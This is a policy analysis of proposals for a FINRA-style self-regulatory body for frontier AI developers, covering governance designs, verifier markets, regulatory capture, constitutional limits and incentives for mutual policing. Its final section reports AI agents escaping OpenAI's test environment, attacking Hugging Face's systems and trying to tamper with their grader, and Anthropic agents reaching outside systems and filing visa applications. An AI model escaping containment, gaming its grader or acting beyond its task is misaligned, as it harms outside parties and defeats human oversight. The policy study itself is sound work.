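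Separate auditors also make it harder to spread lessons and compare results. INPO does both for nuclear plants. Offshore operators hire separate audit firms too, but the Center for Offshore Safety accredits all of those firms, and they follow its guides. The Accord has no equivalent body, though California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

METR comes closest to a shared inspector because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it negotiated different terms with each. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. Anyone comparing METR's two reports will have to account for what each company let METR see.

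A company that left the Forum would lose the warnings, and perhaps some standing with governments and customers. These benefits have not been enough to get xAI to join, and it competes with the members without them.

### Foundations or promises

Defenders of these arrangements see them as a beginning. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" because it already coordinates risk management among most of the companies a regulator would want to cover. He thinks it needs compulsory membership, legal authority and a government supervisor, and that Congress could supply all three. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

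Experience in other industries partly supports this view. Responsible Care eventually required outside certification, and the electric utilities' voluntary council became NERC. But the chemical industry took more than a decade to accept outside auditors, and the utilities went 37 years without binding rules, until Congress acted after the 2003 blackout. INPO was much quicker, and every operator was a member from the start.

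Critics reply that companies keep promises that carry no penalty only as long as it suits them. Thomas himself cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and said that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to sign voluntary commitments on testing, security and sharing information. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep these commitments, and only some said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not prove that they broke their word. A review in the summer of 2024 had found progress on security and on testing models for weaknesses, but less on public reporting of what the models could do, which outsiders most needed.

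Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly the same pledge about evaluators in September, and both at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then gave up its veto over METR's findings, while OpenAI gave its assessors less access than Altman had promised. Neither company faced a penalty for doing less than it had pledged.

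## Proposals for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI

In 2026, several people proposed a version of FINRA for frontier AI, a private body that would write safety rules for the most capable models under a government agency's supervision. Nobody had created one by December. The proposals differ on who would control the body and how it could punish companies that disobeyed it.

### From a law student's article to the Treasury

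In April, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued for a FINRA-style body in the article where he called the Frontier Model Forum a "proto-SRO". He wanted Congress to make membership compulsory for the largest developers and create a new agency to supervise the Forum. The Forum's rules would cover catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act on their own. They would not cover job losses or copyright.

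In June, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in a policy paper that links to Thomas's article. Google names NERC, FINRA, state bar associations and the American Medical Association as precedents. The American Medical Association is an odd choice, because doctors do not have to join it and it cannot take away their licences.

That same month, the government gave developers a reason to want published rules. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which the company temporarily disabled. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these demands excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal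 negotiations.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for a "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. He wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

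Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg did not report what tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC's role would be.

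### A plan without a decision

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, policy experts who include former technology officials, wrote in July that the United States was about to design an AI regulator. By autumn the administration was relying on the voluntary White House Accord. Bessent said in an interview published on 3 October, "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

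The next day Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It must report on AI's risks and what the federal government should do about them. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, though the work may take longer or pass to a permanent agency.

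Most signs so far point away from a new regulator. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Officials said it would leave the industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC, but he argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harm from AI (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force has also asked the President's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. David Sacks, who co-chairs the council, is a venture capitalist who opposes government approval of AI models.

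Bessent and Wiles both belong to the task force, however, and Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". A body like FINRA would fit that description, but so would something much weaker. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed such a body among the ideas that people had "floated". The administration had announced no decision on Bessent's plan. Even a favourable report would not be enough to create the body Thomas has in mind, because only Congress can make membership compulsory.

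### How the plans differ

Thomas published a more detailed design on 30 July that changed several parts of his April proposal. The table compares this design with the other three plans. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

| | Thomas, July | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
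| Who must join | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models, using the same threshold at first | Nobody at first; later, developers whose models reach set benchmark scores would need its approval | Unclear |
| Who pays | Computing providers, through a levy | The industry | Mostly the industry | Unclear |
| Who sits on the board | Industry governors and a slightly larger number of independent ones | Both kinds, in unstated proportions | An independent majority, with technical experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
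| Who supervises | A new supervisor in the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The federal government | The SEC |
| What happens before release | The model must pass safety tests | The developer attests that it followed its own safety framework | Voluntary review at first, then a compulsory test | Some form of vetting |
| Penalties | Extra testing or monitoring; suspension or large fines from the supervisor | None specified | Eventually, no access to the US market for a model that fails | Unclear |
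| Foreign models | Same requirements, but no vote for their developers | Covered in the US market, with mutual recognition between countries | Covered | Unclear |
| Open-weight models | The supervisor sets the rules | No separate treatment | Covered | Unclear |

The plans differ most in what must happen before a release. Google would begin with annual audits of whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, in which the developer summarizes what its models can do and how it tested them. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go only to the FARO.

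An auditor who works from an agreed list of documents will struggle to find what the developer left out of them. The early visits to chemical companies had a similar weakness because they checked plans only on paper. Google presents these audits as a first step. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, it could require outside auditors to test the models directly.

Hassabis proposes that the body start by testing models, which developers would voluntarily submit up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and whether the models deceive people or try to get around safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests about every three months at first and eventually to write secret ones. A developer that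 knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer.

He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. INPO has persuaded individual companies to shut down nuclear plants, but slowing product development across a whole industry is a much larger power and would raise antitrust questions.

The threshold determines who has to follow the rules. Hassabis would let the Standards Body set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier". Thomas would give the decision to the supervisor, because existing members would have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves. His SRO could still advise on the threshold, since the industry's technical knowledge would be useful.

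### Inside Thomas's design

Thomas would begin with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Running continuously, 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. Only a handful of models on the market in July had been trained with that much computing.

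The threshold is based on the computing used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Thomas and Google both want to replace it with a test of abilities. Until then, Thomas would let the supervisor bring under the rules a company that had plainly arranged its work to avoid them.

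In April he wanted every member to have a seat on the board. In July he proposed that members elect a limited number of industry governors, because a seat for each company would make the board too large and let a single company push for rules that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. Their terms would last more than four years and end at different times, and only the board could remove them.

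A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most independent ones. The supervisor could veto a candidate but would not choose one. On a board with seven industry governors and nine independents, four industry governors could block a candidate whom all nine independents supported. If three independents left and the two sides could not agree on replacements, the industry would have a 7-to-6 majority. Thomas does not address such a deadlock, but Congress could prevent an industry majority by letting independent governors stay until their successors take office.

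Thomas also changed his mind about funding. In April he proposed that developers pay fees to the SRO. In July he preferred a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to everyone who buys computing power. To illustrate the effect on developers' influence, suppose customers spend $200bn a year on computing. A 0.2% levy would raise $400m, enough to pay for 250 good AI engineers at Thomas's estimate of about $1m a year each, with $150m left for everything else. A developer that buys $20bn of computing would contribute $40m, or a tenth of the total. If six developers split the same budget equally, each would pay about $67m.

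A developer in a dispute with the SRO's examiners could reduce its levy payments only by buying less computing. NERC has similar protection because electricity users pay its fees. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI, so some of the companies under examination would also collect the levy. Thomas wants the law to set a minimum rate so that no one can underfund the SRO, and a maximum rate so that it can't grow without limit.

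He expects an SRO to write just enough rules to satisfy the law. The supervisor could therefore ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. This combines FERC's power to order NERC to propose a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules. It might have shortened the 14 years the electricity industry took to get a satisfactory winter standard, because FERC could have written one itself.

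The threat of government action depends on the government being able to do the job at a reasonable cost. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the brokers' SRO enforced its rules less strictly when it became more expensive for the government to act. A supervisor that doesn't understand AI well enough to write a workable rule would put little pressure on an AI developers' SRO.

The SRO's examiners would follow a model from the choice of training data through the period after its release, and they would not be the people who designed the tests. Models that a developer used only internally would also have to pass the tests. In the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, models reached external computer systems during tests, before the models were released to the public. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that, but an examiner watching the training might notice the danger.

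The SRO would settle most disputes by agreeing on corrections. It could order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, but the supervisor would handle suspensions and substantial fines. A developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas also wants each developer to name safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee and report new dangers directly to the SRO's board. They might need a licence from the SRO to approve safety tests. An officer pressed to approve a dangerous model would then have a professional reason to refuse, because she could lose her licence for approving it and could take the licence to another employer if she left.

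While Congress considered a law, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. Thomas says such an agreement could protect cooperating companies from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the agreed standards. This would give developers that want government sales a commercial reason to comply, but a developer that sold little to the government could stay out.

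### Foreign developers and open models

Companies in other countries can sell AI to Americans over the internet, so an SRO for American developers alone would miss part of the risk. Competition from China also complicates the plans. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. Claims Journal quoted Sacks as blaming America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

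Thomas would apply the safety requirements to foreign models but would not let their developers vote or sit on the board. Examiners may need security clearances to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and foreign nationals cannot get them. He also thinks Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American rules. To enforce the requirements, the law would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the SRO had certified it. A determined individual could still get access to the model another way, but Thomas expects the ban to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

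Open-weight models are harder to control, because the developer may have no American customers to lose. Thomas would make the company that runs the model in the United States responsible for it. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could use only those. They would also have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards by retraining it. These rules would do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it privately.

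Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models out of the SRO and put them under the supervisor's rules. That would protect them from rules written by their closed-model rivals, but deny them a say in those rivals' standards. Hassabis would give board seats to representatives of the open-source community, who could argue for rules that open developers can meet, though a few seats might not be enough to win a vote.

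Google and Thomas want countries to eventually recognise one another's tests. A model that passed in the United States could then be sold in a partner country without another test, and vice versa. This would save developers money, but each country would have to trust the others not to give their own companies easy tests.

### Who would capture whom

The four plans would give developers some influence over rules that they and their competitors must obey. Critics on the left and the right object to this for different reasons.

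Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that an SRO could be part of AI regulation but not the whole of it (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). He warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Elizabeth Wilkins goes further in *Fear Itself* (2026), rejecting industry self-regulation in favour of democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. The independent governors in Thomas's proposal might not satisfy her, since they need the approval of the industry governors.

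From the right, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects to Amodei's call for outside audits and a coordinated slowdown. Much of the argument would also apply to a FINRA-style body, though Amodei was not proposing one. An audit has a large fixed cost, which a big company can absorb more easily than a start-up. Product liability, by contrast, costs a company more when its product does more harm. The column quotes Sacks, who called Amodei's proposal a bid for "regulatory capture" and questioned METR's independence from Anthropic's investors and staff.

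All the developed plans exempt models below the frontier, which weakens the objection about start-ups. Thomas adds that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would not keep many competitors out. But members could still exclude rivals by writing a rule that suited their own methods, or by demanding tests that were easy for a company with closed models and hard for one with open ones. A start-up that reached the frontier could also face rules its established competitors had already written.

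Thomas's main answer is to limit the industry's votes and publish its proposals for comment. Technology companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public cannot easily follow, and he thinks a formal process would make at least some of it public. But the lobbying would continue. NERC's companies had a formal vote and still blocked a change FERC had ordered, until FERC made NERC change its procedures.

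Supporters and critics can both cite FINRA's history. The SEC strengthened public representation after the odd-eighths scandal, which shows that a government can correct an SRO. But FINRA has since asked the SEC to allow an industry majority in place of the 12-to-10 public majority that Thomas uses as a precedent. Congress could require by law that an AI body have an independent majority, so that the body could not remove the requirement just by persuading its supervisor.

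Ramzanali and Lenhart also object more broadly that AI companies depend on markets for data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, where the government has done little to regulate concentration and surveillance. Rules for a few frontier developers would leave most of these problems untouched, even if the SRO had better governors. This is a good argument against treating an AI SRO as sufficient, but a less convincing one against having an SRO at all, since safety regulators aren't expected to fix market problems too.

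### An agency that understands shares but not models

Bessent's plan would put the AI regulator under the SEC, whose staff already know how to supervise an SRO. Fortune (2026) gives another reason, mistakenly claiming that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. FERC supervises NERC under the 2005 energy law, and Congress has also created supervised SROs for futures trading and horse racing.

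The SEC lacks the experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A private body could do the testing, but the SEC would still have to decide whether the private body's rules were good enough and whether a developer's appeal had merit. If the SEC deferred to the body on technical questions, it would have formal authority over the body without actually supervising it.

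Hassabis partly addresses this problem by having the Standards Body work with federal agencies and the national laboratories, which have experts in weapons and security. The SEC could likewise ask the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for advice. But a developer with a grievance might then have to deal with one agency that understood the model and another that had the legal power to act.

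Thomas prefers to build the supervisor from that centre. He would take the part that tests frontier models out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets voluntary standards and does not regulate, but keep it inside the Commerce Department. The staff would already understand AI but would have to learn how to regulate an SRO. They would also work in a department that exists partly to promote American industry.

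Thomas's choice seems better suited to catastrophic risks. The SEC's experience would help with board elections, appeals and budgets, but the new supervisor could hire people who had done that work. The SEC would probably take longer to learn to evaluate dangerous models. A new agency separate from any department could combine both kinds of expertise from the start. Thomas wanted such an agency in April, but by July he thought Congress might take years to create one.

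### Constitutional limits

Alpine Securities argued in its challenge to FINRA that a private body was using government power with too little supervision, and an AI SRO would face the same challenge. Thomas's proposal would therefore require the supervisor to approve every new SRO rule before it takes effect. Some courts have suggested that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules.

This protection could slow the SRO down. In April he argued for an SRO partly because it could change its tests immediately, with the agency able to object later. If changes to tests count as rules under his July design, the SRO will have to wait for approval of each one. Congress could reduce the delay by having the supervisor approve a general testing procedure and letting the SRO update individual questions within it, but a court might still ask how much freedom the procedure left to the private body.

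An AI company would be more likely to survive having one model suspended during an appeal than a brokerage firm would be to survive expulsion. But competitors release new models every few months, so a long suspension could leave the company with little to sell by the time it won its appeal.

In April Thomas proposed letting the SRO suspend models and fine developers. In July he proposed giving major cases to the supervisor instead, which makes the arrangement easier to defend. The remaining difficulty is a compulsory test before release, because a developer whose model fails loses sales while it appeals, even though nobody has formally suspended the model. A short deadline for the supervisor's review would reduce the harm to the developer without allowing a dangerous model to be released in the meantime.

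Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. Thomas sees the private board as a way to protect AI safety rules from partisan swings, because the president could not dismiss its members. But the law allows a private board to have power over these rules only if it answers to a government supervisor, which the president controls. A supervisor with enough authority to satisfy the courts may also be able to impose the president's wishes on the board.

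Thomas seeks a compromise by limiting the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules. The supervisor would have to take public comments and explain its decisions, which the SRO could challenge in court. These limits would slow a president who wanted to weaken the rules, but they might not stop one who appointed a supervisor that never asked for any rules.

### Could an ordinary agency do it?

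Many of the difficulties above come from giving public power to a private organization. Congress could avoid them by creating an agency to test models, whose leaders would not need approval from the companies it regulated. Amodei's proposed equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration would test models itself, and Ramzanali and Lenhart want an expert agency that would also protect data and promote competition.

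The usual reply is that government cannot hire or move quickly enough. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay market salaries, collect industry fees and skip some of the normal rulemaking steps. But he argues that Congress does not do this, and will not pass a law that lets civil servants earn $1m a year. He notes that it has repeatedly given SROs these advantages.

Thomas overstates the contrast. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and has its own pay scale, though its salaries do not approach $1m. Congress has also created a body partway between an agency and an SRO, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google lists as a precedent. The board inspects the firms that audit public companies. It is legally a private nonprofit and can pay more than the civil service, but the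 SEC, rather than the accounting industry, chooses its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers, so this model gives the president more control than Thomas would like.

An oversight board of this kind would not give developers the votes they are supposed to receive in return for sharing their knowledge. It could still get some of that knowledge through paid secondments and advisory committees, but developers might share less and fight harder against the law. Thomas thinks an SRO is easier to get through Congress because it gives people worried about safety binding rules and gives the industry a role in writing them.

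However, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would transfer FINRA's powers over rules, examinations and enforcement to the SEC. The bill has made little progress, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, and people in the financial industry question whether the SEC could handle the extra work after losing hundreds of employees. Their doubts support Thomas's point about capacity. They also show that people can be dissatisfied with an SRO for decades without replacing it.

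### Licensed verifiers that compete

Another group of proposals would keep private inspectors but let developers choose among them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". The government would set the required results, such as a sufficiently low risk of a certain kind of harm, and license private companies to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these companies, and the companies would compete to find better and cheaper ways of overseeing their customers.

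In the version Thomas describes, a group of experts organized by the government sets the standards and licenses the auditors. A developer needs an auditor's approval before it can deploy a model. The experts are supposed to specify the result an auditor must achieve, but not the method. Thomas objects that the experts cannot know whether an auditor has achieved that result without running their own tests, so the government ends up repeating much of the auditor's work.

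Some duplication would be worthwhile. The experts could retest a small random sample of models and compare the results with the auditors' reports, much as a tax agency checks only some returns. But frontier developers release few models, so a small sample might contain only one or two a year. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the experts might feel obliged to retest every model.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer could join a private governing body certified by the government and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. If the body did its job badly, the government could withdraw its certificate, and every member would lose the protection. According to Thomas, this collective penalty is meant to make developers choose a strict body and care how its other members behave.

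Under Ball's plan, AI developers could lose their legal protection because of a serious lapse at another developer, even if the public did not blame them. The penalty would create an artificial spillover loss. Thomas doubts that the pressure would work in a body with few members. It could also fail in a very large one, because a government might hesitate to expose a whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

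Legal protection can also weaken members' incentive to prevent harm to outsiders. In the hypothetical six-firm industry, the $500m safety measure broke even for the club only when courts made the firm at fault pay more of outsiders' losses. If membership removes that liability, the members have no collective reason to adopt the measure unless the governing body requires it. Outsiders gain from the exchange only if the body's rules prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

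California adopted a law of this kind, SB 813, in September 2026, and the proposed federal Frontier Act takes a similar approach. In the version of SB 813 before the legislature in April, a state commission would license "independent verification organizations". AI companies could choose whether to use one, and those that passed would receive benefits in liability cases. Thomas objected that developers had no direct part in writing the standards, so the commission might know too little about the technology, and that a company could avoid inspection by giving up the benefits.

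The first objection is not decisive, because a verifier could hire people from AI companies and the commission could consult them. The second is more serious, because the offer would attract careful developers that expected to pass, while careless ones might decline it and take their chances in court. The law could still help customers tell the two apart, but it would do little to protect outsiders from developers that declined.

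### Shopping for an easy inspector

If developers can choose their verifier, they may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. The agencies wanted to protect their reputations, but they also risked losing customers to other agencies.

The market for verifying frontier AI would be even smaller. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. If those developers divided their business equally among four verifiers, each verifier would have three customers, and few verifiers could ignore a threat to leave from a customer that provided a third of their income.

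Developers would probably care more about how long approval takes than about the verifier's fee. Suppose a strict verifier takes eight weeks to approve a model and a lenient one takes two. If each week of delay costs the developer $50m in sales, the lenient verifier saves it $300m, so the developer could choose the lenient verifier even if the strict one charged nothing.

The government can discourage leniency by threatening to revoke a verifier's licence. Suppose a licence earns its owner $20m a year, which makes keeping it indefinitely worth about $200m at an interest rate of 10%. If being lenient would bring in another $30m of profit this year, the verifier has a reason to stay strict only if leniency carries more than a 15% chance of losing the licence. To make the threat that convincing, the government would have to check verifiers' work often, which would require many of the experts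 it hoped to avoid hiring.

A simpler remedy is for the licensing authority to assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, so that developers can't choose their own. The verifiers would still have reason to find better methods if the authority gave more work to those whose warnings proved correct. But they would then compete for the authority's approval instead of the developers' business, which would remove much of the original market.

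With a single SRO, a developer that dislikes its examiners cannot hire others. The SRO can also give every model the same test and warn all its members about a weakness it found at one of them. Competing verifiers might keep such discoveries to themselves because they can sell a better test. But if the SRO overlooks a danger, it may overlook it in every developer's models. Several verifiers with different methods are more likely to catch it, provided that one verifier's findings reach the others.

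Developers under a single SRO cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, but they can still try to make the SRO more lenient through their votes, their employees on its committees and their influence over its governors. The independent majority in Thomas's proposal and the supervisor's power to write rules are supposed to prevent this. Verifiers in a market have no such protection against pressure from their customers unless the government provides it.

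Some of the designs could be combined. Google's FARO would oversee independent auditors, and Thomas allows for an SRO that keeps outside auditors but sets detailed requirements for their work. The Center for Offshore Safety only accredits auditors, but an AI SRO could also assign them. That would stop developers from shopping for auditors, but the auditors' income would depend on a body in which the developers have votes.

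## Whether frontier AI developers have reason to police one another

Most designs for a FINRA-style body rely on Congress to make developers join. Developers would voluntarily maintain a strict body only if one company's failure hurt the others, as an accident at one reactor threatens every nuclear utility. Several failures in 2026 give some evidence on whether AI works the same way.

### What one company's failure cost the rest

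In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they tried to tamper with the system grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes this as the first verifiable case of a major developer losing control of its own model during a structured test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and its work on Astra, its next model.

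In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if the intrusion had happened to it. He asked the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Regulators treated the problem as extending beyond OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law, sent subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. It demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a report that the agency would later send demands to other AI companies.

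But Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests, and between May and August its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk. The FTC might have investigated Anthropic even if OpenAI's agents had not reached outside systems.

The visa applications are a clearer example of a spillover, because one company's mistake could create a legal duty for every developer. They were the first case for the government's Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan reports. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the applications as a reason to consider making all developers report their incidents.

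Members of Congress also proposed rules for the whole industry, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced on 9 September, would have a federal standards agency develop ways to identify and control AI agents, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, so they had probably begun drafting it before the intrusion.

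AI developers have so far faced only questions and threats of regulation, much less than nuclear utilities feared after Three Mile Island. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and then signed an accord that left the companies to police themselves.

### When a rival's failure is good for business

A developer may also gain from a rival's accident. In the invented industry of six firms, an accident cost the firm that had it $10bn and each of the others $2bn. If customers instead left that firm and each rival gained $1bn, the six firms together would lose only $5bn. Cutting the yearly risk by one percentage point would then be worth $50m to the club, but $100m to the firm itself.

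| Effect of an accident on each rival | Loss to all six firms | Yearly value of the measure to the club |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $2bn through public alarm | $20bn | $200m |
| Loses $2bn through alarm but gains $1bn in new business | $15bn | $150m |
| None | $10bn | $100m |
| Gains $1bn in new business | $5bn | $50m |

Suppose the measure costs $80m a year. If firms gain from their rivals' accidents, each would still adopt it, because it would get $100m of protection. But if all six firms dropped it, each would save $80m, lose that $100m, and gain $50m from the extra accidents at the other five, leaving it $30m better off. A club of such firms would therefore ask for less safety than its members would choose on their own.

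Carmakers have made a roughly similar bargain. Several worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. The European Commission fined them about $1bn.

The evidence that AI developers gain from each other's troubles is mostly indirect. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They would probably not feel that pressure if rivals gained nothing from a company's pause. Amodei also presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to make AI safer without giving up commercial advantage.

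In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If so, some of that business may have gone to its rivals. He also says that safety helps attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company and gives no figures, but the account is plausible. It also means that a developer that disgraces itself may lose good engineers to its competitors.

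Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. If he is right, the prospect of losing sales may be enough to make a company careful. But those customers may buy from a competitor instead, so this incentive gives developers little reason to help one another.

Investors did not seem to expect the summer's incidents to hurt the whole industry much. Clubic reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations of $1tn or more.

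Some companies share a competitor's losses because they own part of it. Microsoft, which develops its own models, owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical newsletter article. If an accident reduced OpenAI's value by $10bn, Microsoft would lose about $2.7bn on its stake. That gives Microsoft a reason to care about safety at OpenAI, but not at Anthropic or xAI.

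Whether developers have reason to police one another probably depends most on the size of the accident they fear. After a minor break-in or an embarrassing test, some customers may switch to another developer. A disaster is more likely to bring restrictions on everyone. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Developers therefore have a much stronger shared interest in preventing disasters than ordinary harm. Responsible Care fits this pattern, since it seems to have reduced accidents at chemical plants but not routine pollution.

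### What a club could withhold

Shared losses alone would not hold a club together, because it also needs something valuable to withhold from members that skip the precautions.

A club of AI developers could offer its members early access to a powerful model. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a group of organizations used a model called Mythos Preview to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure and shared what they learned. Anthropic said the model was far more capable than any the public could use. Such access is probably worth more to a member than the warnings the Frontier Model Forum circulates. But Anthropic controls the access, and its competitors would not want their membership to depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

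Cloud companies could refuse to rent computing power to a developer that failed safety tests. This would have little effect on a developer with its own data centres, and competing cloud companies that jointly refused to serve a developer would risk an antitrust case. The government could refuse to buy from non-members, but this would matter only to developers with large government contracts. Developers would find it harder to do without a licence to release models, but only a government could require one.

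Thomas suggests another reason for members to enforce the rules. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually benefit if the club enforces it against the rest. A developer that has already built good monitoring, for instance, would like its competitors to pay for monitoring too. This could help the club enforce its existing rules. But members might enforce the rules that hurt their rivals most, which may not be the ones that best protect the public.

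### Liability and insurance

American officials have said that developers are responsible for what their agents do. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that a developer should be liable if it instructs agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack. The Super Intelligence Force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). WLRN cites a report that a draft Senate bill would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harm their models cause.

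These statements and drafts do not guarantee that a victim can recover money. Under ordinary law, the victim would usually have to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. That could be difficult if an agent did something nobody had asked it to do and the developer had tried to prevent. Eight states have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, but that case concerns young users' safety and mental health, not agents that break into computers.

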